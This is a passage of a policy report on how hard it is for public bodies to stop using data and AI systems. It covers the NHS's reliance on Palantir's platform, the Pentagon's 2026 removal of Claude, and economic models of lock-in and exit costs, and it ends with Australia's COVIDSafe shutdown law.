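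Palantir had more than three years of experience with NHS data by the time it won the competition, and many NHS staff already knew its software. It would have had these advantages even if every official had behaved impeccably. The transition contract is more ambiguous evidence. It paid Palantir during the competition, but without it a rival would have had to take over critical products on its first day, which might have deterred rivals from bidding.

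NHS England responds that it ran a tender open to any eligible supplier, and that several assessors scored the bids against published criteria. Oracle and IBM were among the losing bidders, so Palantir had serious competitors. The result alone can't show how much of Palantir's winning margin came from its head start.

#### Who owns what

The two sides contradict each other most directly on ownership. The MP Martin Wrigley argues that the NHS will be left with "no software, no improvements and no intellectual property" when the subscription ends. He says the contract gives the supplier ownership of all specially written software, according to TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'*. NHS England says it owns whatever it commissions, including products its own staff have built, while Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry.

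The most valuable thing on NHS England's list may be what it calls the canonical data model, a common way of describing dates, patients, beds and treatments across the health service. Foundry has its own "ontology", a set of terms and the relations between them, such as a patient occupying a bed, and Palantir's engineers map the knowledge of NHS staff into that format. If the NHS holds a complete version of the model in an open format, another supplier can start from it. If parts of the model depend on Palantir's property, a new supplier has to work those parts out again. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, explained this to the health committee and advised it to obtain warranties from Palantir that the model is clean.

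Even with a clean model, not everything would transfer. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault in which each hospital has a safety deposit box. A customer who changes banks can take the contents, but the tools that helped make them stay in the vault. Staff would know what they had built without fully understanding the tools behind it. The invented agency has the same problem with its configurations. NHS England could therefore own a product and still have to rebuild it to run on other software.

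#### NHS England's safeguards

NHS England also relies on the design of the platform. Foundry sits on top of hospital systems, and the patient record systems remain the primary clinical record. Hospitals can export data at any time. The contract includes terms for moving data and services to another supplier or back to the NHS. NHS England says its own staff develop and maintain many of the national products.

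The first of these safeguards is probably the most useful. A hospital that lost Foundry would still have its patients' records, so it would be much better off than an agency whose files consist of scores. In-house staff also help because people who maintain a product can explain it to a new supplier, though being skilled with Foundry does not make them skilled with its replacement.

The platform has a "Solution Exchange", through which other suppliers can offer applications, and NHS England also counts this as protection. Shadbolt questioned whether a competitor could offer, for example, a different application for cancer patients and have it tested against the existing one, and said that this was not the situation at present. In any case, a rival's application for Foundry does not make it easier to leave Foundry.

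The limited term did give ministers a date on which to decide, but NHS England had no replacement ready for that date, so its right to leave was of little use. In July 2026, a House of Commons motion, UK Parliament's *EDM (Early Day Motion) 524* (2026), described a credible, funded and time-bound exit strategy as essential. Thirty-three MPs signed it.

#### How far the lock-in reaches

Hospitals vary widely in how much they rely on the platform. In June 2026 NHS England counted 139 trusts as "live" on it, but The Week cites a report in the London Review of Books that 52 of them used none of its applications. Those 52 could presumably leave immediately. Hennessy told the committee that trusts with good systems of their own had seen less reason to join, and that those that had started with spreadsheets and paper benefited most. He agreed that the latter now run the greatest risk of being locked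 in. They have no modern system to return to, and a hospital that stopped using its spreadsheets three years ago would have to rebuild them.

Greater Manchester's regional body built its own platform from separate components that it can replace one at a time, which shows that a different approach is feasible. Hennessy and Shadbolt cautioned against reading too much into this example. The Manchester platform serves the people who plan and pay for care, while a hospital needs software for its daily work. Shadbolt thought that a fully British replacement would be "a stretch" and that the NHS would have to consider carefully how long to allow for the change.

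*One end date is not an exit*, by the newsletter writer europeanpowell, reports that the British housing ministry replaced Palantir's software and says it saved millions, and that five police forces in the East Midlands ended a trial of it. The article also cites a report that the electricity grid operator awarded Palantir a contract without competition because the operator's critical processes depended too heavily on the software. These are second-hand accounts from a critic of the company, but together they suggest that how hard it is for an agency to leave depends more on what it has built on the software than on who supplied it.

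The NHS meets one part of the definition of operational lock-in, since ministers reportedly kept Palantir because removing it would be too disruptive. The other part, that the NHS would not adopt the system today, is harder to establish. NHS England has acknowledged that its figures can't show whether the platform caused the improvements it reported, because nobody controlled for other factors. Imperial College London is evaluating the platform, but its final report is due in 2029, by which time the government should have nearly finished choosing a supplier for the next contract.

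Hegarty and other campaigners want Palantir out of the NHS, and the government has promised to reduce its dependence on any single supplier. Both aims concern the vendor. In April 2026 the junior health minister Zubir Ahmed told MPs that the platform would remain an important part of patient care, and that it was still undecided who would hold the contract. A rival could win the next tender, take over every hospital by 2029 and leave the NHS just as reliant on a shared data platform. Similarly, an agency that had delegated its decisions to an AI system could change vendors without bringing its officers any closer to deciding claims themselves.

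## Whether an order to stop works on an agency that depends on the system

The Pentagon changed vendors in 2026 because the government ordered it to stop using Anthropic's Claude. Its staff had used Claude for a year or more to analyse intelligence, plan operations and write software, and many wanted to keep it. This makes the case the best available test of whether an agency that depends on an AI system stops using it when told to.

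Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes and argued that a supplier's restrictions could make the software fail during an operation.

### Seven months to stop

President Trump gave the order on 27 February 2026. He told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for those using its products at various levels, such as the Department of Defense, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho. The Pentagon therefore had until 27 August. Also on 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

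Hegseth sent the formal notices designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 4 March under two statutes, according to an Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 5 March a defense official described the designation as "effective immediately". But Manson and Eastland, in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, report that American forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran, and that it had become central to them.

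An internal memo signed by the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then allowed exemptions for units that could not stop in time. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*, it limited them to "rare and extraordinary circumstances" and to critical work for which "no viable alternative exists". Applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risks, and senior leaders would decide. The memo gave priority to removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". No known account reports how many units applied for an exemption or whether any received one.

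Granting exemptions only where no alternative exists favors the units that have prepared least. A unit that had kept a second tool, or people who could do the work by hand, would not qualify.

Meanwhile the order lost part of its legal basis. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one of the two designations and the president's instruction to federal agencies. The other designation stayed in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that on 27 August, the day the six months ran out, Lin permanently struck down the designation she had blocked. A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as "not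 entirely aligned" on the company.

Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models by 10 September and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, partly because the model's restrictions had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

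On 5 October, 39 days after the deadline, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson gave the same statement to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. MyJoyOnline, which carried the BBC's report, said the reason for the delay is unclear.

The dispute was still in court in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. For now, defence contractors must still comply with the removal order (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic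 FASCSA Designation*). Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again.

### What slowed the removal

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying that replacing one model with another on a classified network is simple. The swap takes minutes, according to the magazine. Getting the replacement approved and rebuilding what depends on the model take far longer.

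Software needs a security certification before it can run on a military network. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of a contractor that helped the military adopt chatbots, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, says even installing Microsoft Office on a military network "takes months and months and months".

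By Saunders's estimate, a replacement started on the day of the order would have been ready between February and August 2027. The department says it finished in just over seven months. Perhaps Saunders was too pessimistic, or officials hurried the approvals because the defense secretary wanted results. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems. It was still testing possible replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

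Staff and contractors had also built a great deal on Claude. Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Developers in the department would also lose the agents (programs in which a model carries out many steps by itself) that they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so someone has to retest each one.

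The users had to relearn part of their job as well. People who work with a model for months learn which of its answers need checking. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The risk is greatest for the people who knew Claude best and built the most around it.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

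An office that thought a settlement was possible had good reason to wait. Suppose that moving to another model takes 20 weeks of staff time, moving back takes 10, and a rushed move just before the deadline takes 25. Moving at once then takes 20 weeks if the ban lasts and 30 if it ends, while waiting takes 25 weeks if the ban lasts and none if it ends. If both outcomes are equally likely, moving at once takes 25 weeks on average and waiting takes 12.5. On these figures, waiting takes less staff time on average whenever the chance of a settlement is above one in seven.

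Such offices repeatedly had reason to hope. A judge blocked part of the order within a month, Lutnick's comments differed from the Pentagon's, and in September Trump hosted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for dinner. An agency with an expiring emergency authority must likewise judge whether it will be renewed. If its managers think Parliament will probably extend the act, they will put off hiring the officers they would need if it lapsed.

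But one official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". The calculation above leaves out any penalty for missing the deadline, and a credible penalty would change the result.

### Whether Claude had left Maven

Michael said on 10 September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before the October statement, for research, analysis and intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Several also said that its intelligence work with Claude ran partly through Maven, though the BBC's report is less clear that this use continued into that week.

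Michael was speaking on the record about a programme he oversees, but he had a strong incentive to report success. The BBC spoke to contractors, former officials and others familiar with the department's use of AI, several of them anonymously. One was describing a demonstration of Maven from months before, and others may also have been describing what they had seen earlier. Their account still deserves some weight, because the department did not announce that it had stopped until the BBC asked about what they had said.

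Both accounts could be largely true. Palantir may have moved Maven's main functions while some teams kept using Claude for particular jobs. Michael also didn't say what his 90% figure counted. If he was counting systems, a few analysts working on Iran could have used Claude heavily in the remaining 10%. A log of how often people used each model on each network would settle this, but nobody has published one.

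Michael was less categorical on 20 November. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post about the interview. His qualified answer may just be loose wording. Some use might have continued, for example in cyber defence, because in May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter that the whole government was handling. No known report says that any use continued.

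The evidence supports a large fall in use by September and a formal end in October, but it doesn't establish that the last user stopped on 5 October.

### Where the work went

Most of the work these accounts describe went to other AI models. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks, and by October some military departments had adopted its tools more widely. Michael said people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models may have improved in between, and Michael and the contractor had different interests in the comparison.

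| Work done with Claude | Where it went | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and targeting work in Maven | ChatGPT and Grok, according to Michael | Vendor substitution |
| Sifting data with custom agents | New agents on other models, if developers rebuilt them | Probably vendor substitution |
| Searching large datasets | Microsoft Excel, in some cases | Reversion, at least for a time |
| Writing software with Claude Code | No known account | Unclear |

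The use of Excel, which an official described to Reuters, is the only sign of reversion in these accounts. It dates from March, when the replacements were not ready, so it may have been a stopgap. The official also thought the change wasteful.

Even this returned a task more than a decision. Kahn compares the Pentagon's use of Claude to a chatbot that sits on top of other software and isn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. But the BBC's sources said staff fed Maven's data into Claude and other models to identify possible targets, and often used the technology to help prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. A summary can determine what a commander decides if the commander reads nothing else. Nobody outside the department knows how often that happened, so it isn't clear how much of this work was delegation in the strict sense.

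Michael concluded from the dispute that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He said the department now wanted several, because the leading company changes from month to month. Having several suppliers would make it easier for the department to drop one, but also easier never to work without AI, since another model would always be available.

The department seems to want to use AI more. Vincent quotes an official with access to GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI on unclassified work, who tells staff not to bring in any product they haven't run through AI at least once. Another official said the platform was still too limited, and that work that would take four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a personal subscription to Claude. This person was comparing a good AI tool with a restricted one, so the figure doesn't measure how well people work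 without AI.

Changing suppliers did not remove every restriction either. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two resemble the limits Anthropic wanted, though the companies may word and enforce them differently.

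### What each view can claim

People who expect a delegation to end when its legal basis does can cite this order as evidence. The department was at war and its staff preferred the tool, but by its own account it gave the tool up only about five weeks late. The threat to careers encouraged compliance, much as legal liability might deter an official from using a system after its authority expires.

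The contrast with the rest of the government strengthens this argument. After Judge Lin's ruling in March, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, put Anthropic back in its catalogue. On 27 October it announced an agreement giving agencies a 40% discount on Claude. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports Anthropic's claim that weekly users of its government product had increased about eightfold since February. Official use ended where the order kept its legal force and grew where a court had blocked it. The figures come from the company and have no independent confirmation, and civilian use might have grown quickly even without the ruling. Still, if the law had made no difference, use in the two parts of the government would probably have been more similar.

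But the Pentagon stopped using one company's product, not AI in general. Someone who expects dependence to outlast authority would reply that the Pentagon obeyed because it could give the work to another AI system, and that it still missed the deadline. The exemption memo and the continued use of Claude in the war both fit that reply, but the evidence doesn't support much more, because nobody asked the Pentagon to work without AI and saw it fail. The staff who went back to Excel evidently still knew how to use it, which is slight evidence against a loss of skill. They had relied on Claude for perhaps a year or two, and no known report links its arrival to the dismissal of analysts, so the case has no equivalent of the 120 officers who left the invented benefits agency.

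Some evidence also supports the view that people keep a system because it is better. Staff praised Claude when their superiors wanted to be rid of it, so their praise was probably sincere. Several described other models as worse, and one official believed that the switch reduced productivity. If Michael is right that soldiers now prefer ChatGPT, the forced change may even have been an improvement that they would not have chosen themselves. However, all of these people were comparing one AI model with another, so their preferences can't show whether analysts do better work with AI than they did before it arrived.

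### How an order differs from an expiry

The Pentagon's leaders wanted Claude removed and said so repeatedly over seven months. When an emergency authority expires, there may be no one pushing as hard for the system's removal. The officials who would have to enforce the expiry may be the ones who bought the system and now run the service that depends on it. Agencies are therefore probably less likely to comply with an expiry than with an order like the Pentagon's.

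The Pentagon was also not under a general ban on AI. It had bought Claude through ordinary procurement, and the legal objection applied only to Anthropic, so the department could lawfully buy another company's model the next day. Once its act expired, the hypothetical agency could not lawfully buy a model from any supplier, so it would have to do all of its work the way the Pentagon did some searches for a time in March.

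Other features of the case made stopping unusually hard. The war began the day after the order, so people would have had to replace the tool during operations that relied on it. They also had a reason to delay, because the lawsuits meant a judge might restore Claude at any moment. An agency whose crisis has passed by the expiry date would avoid the first problem, but it would face similar uncertainty if Parliament were still debating renewal.

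Most public information about the Pentagon's use comes from anonymous sources or from officials defending a policy. But even by the official account, the department needed more than the six months allowed, although it had determined leaders, several willing suppliers and plenty of analysts. An agency that has to give the work back to people should plan for longer.

### The two models that Anthropic switched off

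A second American order in 2026 stopped two AI models far more quickly. On 12 June the Department of Commerce used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to separate foreign users from Americans, as a legal article on Mondaq explains, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access.

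This order bound the supplier, whereas the Pentagon's staff had to stop using the system themselves. A supplier that runs a model in its own data centres can cut off every customer at once, and nobody can deliberately delay the change. The customers then have to manage without the model, and their contracts may not help them. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, without being liable for the customer's losses.

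No known account describes what users did during those 18 days. They could have switched to an older model or another company's, done the work by hand, or waited. Anthropic had released both models only on 9 June, three days before the order, so hardly anyone can have stopped using a manual procedure because of them. The suspension shows that a government can make a supplier stop within days, but it offers no evidence about an agency that has relied on a system for eighteen months.

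## How to tell lock-in from a preference for the new system

Suppose the invented benefits agency still runs its AI system five years after the crisis, on a sound legal basis. Its managers say the system is better than what it replaced. The officers' union says the agency couldn't stop using it even if it wanted to. Both would expect the system to stay, so its survival doesn't show who is right. Someone has to work out whether the agency would keep the system if it could leave without expense or disruption.

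### How early choices bind later ones

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. Once more drivers happen to use one side, everyone else joins them, even if the other side would have been better in the long run. The choice has *increasing returns*, meaning that an option becomes more valuable to each person as more people choose it. The *Economic Journal* later published the paper as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

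An example from the article, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reprint in their critical survey *Path Dependence*, compares two technologies. The payoff to the next adopter depends on how many people have already chosen the same one:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

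The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. That makes A more attractive to later adopters, and no one ever adopts B. Each adopter chooses sensibly from the payoffs available, but after 100 adoptions A yields 20, while B would have yielded 34 after the same number.

Arthur's fuller model adds chance to this example. Half the adopters lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. A long enough run of people who prefer A improves A so much that people who prefer B start choosing it too, and from then on nobody picks B. Arthur finds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may do little to change this outcome.

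Arthur assumes that each adopter's old equipment has just worn out, so nobody can wait. An agency with ten times its usual number of claims is in much the same position. It buys whatever works that month, even though software that only prepared files for officers might have served it better over ten years.

### The reply from Liebowitz and Margolis

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis object that the example leaves out what people do to avoid getting stuck with the worse option. If adopters know all the payoffs and expect a hundred others to join them, they will choose B from the start. And if a company owns B, it can pay the first users to take it and recover the money from later ones. With the figures above, a hundred adopters would gain 1,750 in total from B and 1,450 from A, so B's owner could outbid A's. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B,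 apparently because they counted one step too many.) A mistake can therefore last only if someone knows that B is better but fails to profit from it, and adopters can see only their own next payoff.

They use *path dependence* for any outcome that depends on earlier choices, and they divide it into three degrees. In the first degree, an earlier choice binds people but does no harm. In the second, people come to regret the choice, but they couldn't have known better when they made it. In the third, people end up with a worse outcome even though someone knew, or could have found out, that a better one was available. Only the third degree is a remediable error. All switching costs count, so people who stay because a change would cost more than it gains are not making a mistake.

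The invented agency could fit any of the three degrees of path dependence. If it foresaw that the system would be hard to leave and judged this worthwhile, the path dependence is first-degree. If it learns in year three that the system handles seasonal workers badly, and no test could have revealed this earlier, the path dependence is second-degree. It is third-degree if managers knew in month six that losing 120 officers would make a return impractical and could have kept enough of them for a modest sum, but did not. That was an error even if keeping the system is now the best choice.

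Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare in markets, and they dispute the usual examples. August Dvorak himself supervised a Navy study that favoured his keyboard over the standard one. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a head start of about two years, but VHS overtook it because the larger VHS cassettes could record for longer.

Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about governments. In 1998 they noted that nobody can get rich by selling people a better government the way a company can by selling a better product, and that people can't always refuse the deal. This weakens their reply where an AI system competes with manual work. A vendor can make a cheap first offer, as Palantir did with its £1 offer to the NHS, and hope to earn the money back later. Nobody owns the manual method of deciding claims, so no company will subsidise an agency's first forty recruits. The subsidies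 Liebowitz and Margolis rely on to correct mistakes would favour the AI system whether or not it was better.

### A model of one agency

Arthur's model has many adopters. For a single agency a simpler one will do, with four quantities:

- s is the AI system's yearly net benefit to the agency, compared with manual work.
- K is the one-off cost of adopting the system.
- E is the exit cost.
- r is the yearly discount rate, which converts future money into today's.

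If s stays the same every year, it is worth s/r today. At a discount rate of 5%, £1m a year for ever is worth £20m. An agency without the system adopts it if s/r exceeds K. An agency that already has it reverts if s/r falls below −E, because leaving then costs less than the losses it would avoid.

If K = £20m, E = £30m and r = 5%, the agency adopts the new system when s is above £1m a year and reverts when s is below −£1.5m. Between those figures, it keeps the system it already has. Two agencies with identical claims, wages and software could then differ permanently in whether they use the new system because only one of them had a crisis.

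| Yearly benefit s | Would it adopt the system today? | Would it leave if leaving were free? | What an agency with the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above £1m | Yes | No | Keeps it, from preference |
| £0 to £1m | No | No | Keeps it, sensibly |
| −£1.5m to £0 | No | Yes | Keeps it, because of lock-in |
| Below −£1.5m | No | Yes | Reverts |

Identifying lock-in requires asking both questions in the table. At s = £0.5m the system is worth £10m, so a new adopter would not pay £20m for it. But the agency has already spent that money and would keep the system even if leaving were free, so the exit cost is not why it stays. The agency stays because leaving is expensive only when s is below zero. The legal scholar Mark Roe, whom Liebowitz and Margolis cite, calls this "semi-strong" path dependence, in which the chosen path is not the best but not worth fixing.

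Managers who chose a system are unreliable judges of whether they would choose it again. People who don't have it are more informative, because the difficulty of leaving it doesn't influence their answer. Aulnay-sous-Bois lost its camera software in 2023, and its mayor still wants it back, which points to a preference. English hospitals with good systems of their own saw less reason to join the NHS platform, which suggests that the benefit to them doesn't justify switching.

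Analysts can also easily mistake lock-in for preference by measuring s against the wrong baseline. If the invented agency's analysts compare the AI system with the 80 officers who remain, instead of the full staff from before the crisis, s will look large, but much of it will reflect the damage from losing staff. The exit cost already includes replacing those staff, so the analysts would be counting the same loss twice.

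### How large a penalty has to be

Now suppose the authority has expired and continued use is unlawful. Let p be the expected yearly penalty, which is the chance of a penalty in a given year multiplied by its size. Staying is then worth (s − p)/r, and the agency reverts only if this is less than −E, which means p must exceed s + rE.

With s = £4m, the penalty p must exceed £5.5m a year to make the agency stop using the system, because £4m offsets the system's usefulness and £1.5m offsets the exit cost. Even if reverting were free, a penalty of £3m a year would not make this agency stop. An agency that ignores an expiry date may therefore not be locked in at all.

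If the chance that a court penalises the agency in any year is one in ten, each penalty has to exceed £55m. Suppose instead that only claimants enforce the law, and that each successful challenge costs the agency £2,000. More than 2,750 claimants would have to win every year, and people who have just lost a few weeks' benefit may not be able to afford a lawyer. Weak enforcement is least effective against the systems that agencies find most useful. Officials may also care less about fines, which come out of public money, than about their own careers, as one official said of the Pentagon's ban on Claude.

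The penalty must be far higher if managers expect Parliament to restore the permission after a year. To obey for that year, the agency would pay £30m to leave, lose £1.5m in interest on that sum, give up £4m of benefit and perhaps pay £20m to adopt the system again. The penalty would have to exceed £55.5m, about ten times the yearly figure for a permanent ban. Where leaving and returning cost little, the penalty need only slightly exceed s. The European message providers were probably close to this position in 2021, when some of them apparently stopped scanning during a temporary gap in the law.

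### What uncertainty adds

So far s has been known and constant. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), Dixit studies a firm whose selling price moves unpredictably. The firm gives up the chance to wait when it enters a market, and the chance to benefit from any improvement when it leaves. It therefore enters only when the price more than covers its running costs and the interest on the entry cost. It leaves only when the price is below running costs by more than the interest on the exit cost. The gap between the two prices produces *hysteresis*, in which a change persists after its cause has gone. Dixit finds significant hysteresis even when the costs of entering and leaving are small.

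In the agency model, the two limits already given are the interest on K, £1m, and the interest on E, £1.5m. Uncertainty pushes them further apart. Suppose s is −£2m this year. If it were certain to stay there, the agency should revert, because it would pay £30m to avoid losses worth £40m. But suppose that after a year s will settle permanently at either −£1m or −£3m, with equal chances. If the agency waits, it loses £2m in the first year. It then keeps the system if s is −£1m, at a cost of £20m, or reverts for £30m if s is −£3m. The average cost of waiting is £27m, or £25.7m in today's money, which is less than the £30m cost of reverting now.

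An agency might be unsure about next year's claims, the vendor's next price or whether a better version of the software is coming, and any of these could justify delay. Companies behave similarly. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) observes that firms stay in business for long periods while making operating losses.

Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models an exception in which a firm runs a research project with an unpredictable outcome. In the model, the firm may abandon the project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit. An agency still testing a system may be closer to this case than to Dixit's.

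Waiting is also less attractive if the exit cost is rising. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) notes that an ordinary firm pays to hire workers when it enters a market and pays severance when it leaves. The invented agency instead has to hire when it leaves the AI system, and hiring costs more as experienced officers retire and fewer people remain to teach recruits. Suppose E rises from £30m to £40m during the year of waiting. The average cost of waiting is then about £30.5m in today's money, so the agency should revert at once. On these figures, a rise of £9m is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting.

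A growing exit cost can also make it rational to keep a system that the agency once had good reason to leave. Suppose the system loses £1m a year, so leaving is worth £20m, and the exit cost starts at nothing and grows by £10m a year. In month eighteen, leaving costs £15m, for a net gain of £5m. At the end of year three it costs £30m, and staying is cheaper. An auditor who arrived then would find it rational to keep the bad system, and would miss the earlier chance to leave at a gain unless she also asked what the agency could have done eighteen months before.

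### Costs that the agency does not pay

All these decisions depend on the agency's own benefit. Suppose the system saves the agency £4m a year but its wrongful refusals cost claimants £6m. Counting both, s is −£2m, which is below −£1.5m, so reverting would be worthwhile. The agency counts only its own £4m, so it keeps the system. A penalty equal to the harm would lead it to revert, because £6m is more than the £5.5m needed.

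But claimants would bear some of the exit cost too. If returning to manual decisions delayed payments to tens of thousands of people, at a cost to them of £20m, the full exit cost would be £50m. The system would then have to lose more than £2.5m a year before reversion was worthwhile, and on these figures it should stay. Counting the people affected doesn't always favour reversion, but it does strengthen the case for keeping the exit cost low from the start.

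Accountability is harder to include because it has no market price. A refused claimant may want a person who can explain the decision and answer for it, even when the decision is correct. Wuttke and colleagues measured people's sense of lost control on a seven-point scale, which doesn't give it a monetary value.

Members can at least use the model to work out how highly they would have to value accountability to reject or remove the system. If s is £4m, they should reject it at the outset if they value accountability at more than £3m a year. Once the agency has adopted it, they should remove it only if they value accountability at more than £5.5m a year. A Parliament that put the value at £4m would not have approved the system in ordinary times, but would keep it after the crisis. For an agency that decides 520,000 claims a year, £5.5m is about £10.60 a claim. It is easier for members to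 debate whether human judgement is worth £10.60 a claim than to debate the value of accountability in general.

The benefit may also change as people use the system. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's equation to people who hand work to AI. In Arthur's version, an adopter's payoff is a fixed amount plus a gain that grows with the number of other adopters. Hila replaces the fixed amount with quality divided by effort:

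U(n) = P(n)/C + gn

U is the benefit to one user, n the number of users, P the quality of the results and C the effort they take. The last term, gn, is the gain from doing what others do. (Hila writes r instead of g, but here r is the discount rate.) Quality may rise at first, but beyond some level of use it falls, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Individuals keep delegating because it saves effort and because anyone who still checks everything falls behind those who don't. In the end, everyone stays because exit costs are high, even though the arrangement serves them less and less well.

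Hila's argument is theoretical, with no data. Hila discusses exit costs but leaves them out of the equation. The argument assumes that many users choose for themselves, that they gain by joining the majority, and that quality eventually falls. These assumptions fit a single agency loosely, since its officers don't choose whether to use the system and the agency has no competitors to keep up with. The assumption about quality is the most relevant to an agency, because officers who have stopped judging claims may not notice that quality has fallen.

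Dividing quality by effort can also hide a large drop in quality. If AI cuts the effort from 10 units to 2, quality can fall from 100 to 20 and the ratio will be the same as it was under manual work. An agency that judges its system by claims decided per hour of officers' time has a similar problem, because that figure can keep rising while the decisions get worse.

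## Whether expiry terms can be written to cover operations

A defender of expiry dates can accept the evidence about lost staff, rebuilt data systems and long contracts, and still argue that the expiry terms were badly drafted. The hypothetical Parliament set a date for the permission to end. It could also have set terms for the work, for example by requiring the vendor to hand over the files by a certain date and a certain number of officers to be ready to decide claims by then.

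Legislatures tend to leave such terms out. In *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of France, Israel and Germany, Johnson argues that constitutions specify who can declare an emergency and how, but that democracies "assume reversion without institutionalizing it". An October 2026 Cato Institute article proposes limiting the emergency powers that American governors might claim in an AI crisis by requiring an objective trigger, legislative approval within a short period such as 14 days, and a fixed duration and scope. These limits concern a governor's response to dangerous AI, not an agency's use of AI, but they also omit staff, records and contracts. Australia's Parliament went further in 2020, at least for data.

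### The Australian law that covered the shutdown

COVIDSafe was a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. If a user tested positive for COVID-19, a state health official could ask them to upload those records, and could then trace their contacts. The app is a test of whether a statute can make an agency switch off a system and delete its data, as well as withdraw permission to use it. Because the app made no decisions about anyone, it can't show how a delegation ends.

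Under section 94P of Australia's Privacy Act, once the health minister declared the COVIDSafe app's data period over, the department running the app had to stop collecting data and withdraw the app from download. It then had to delete all the app's data from the national store as soon as reasonably practicable, and afterwards inform the minister, users and the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The dates below come from the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Additional legacy information on the COVIDSafe App* (2023) and the OAIC's review, *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* (2022).

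| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2020 | The government launches the app |
| 14 May 2020 | Parliament passes the law that governs its data |
| 31 July 2022 | The health minister signs the determination that ends the data period |
| 16 August 2022 | Collection stops and the app leaves the Apple and Google stores |
| 30 September 2022 | The department deletes the data store and its backups |
| 12 and 18 October 2022 | The department informs the regulator, then the minister |
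| 16 November 2022 | The repeal of the law takes effect |

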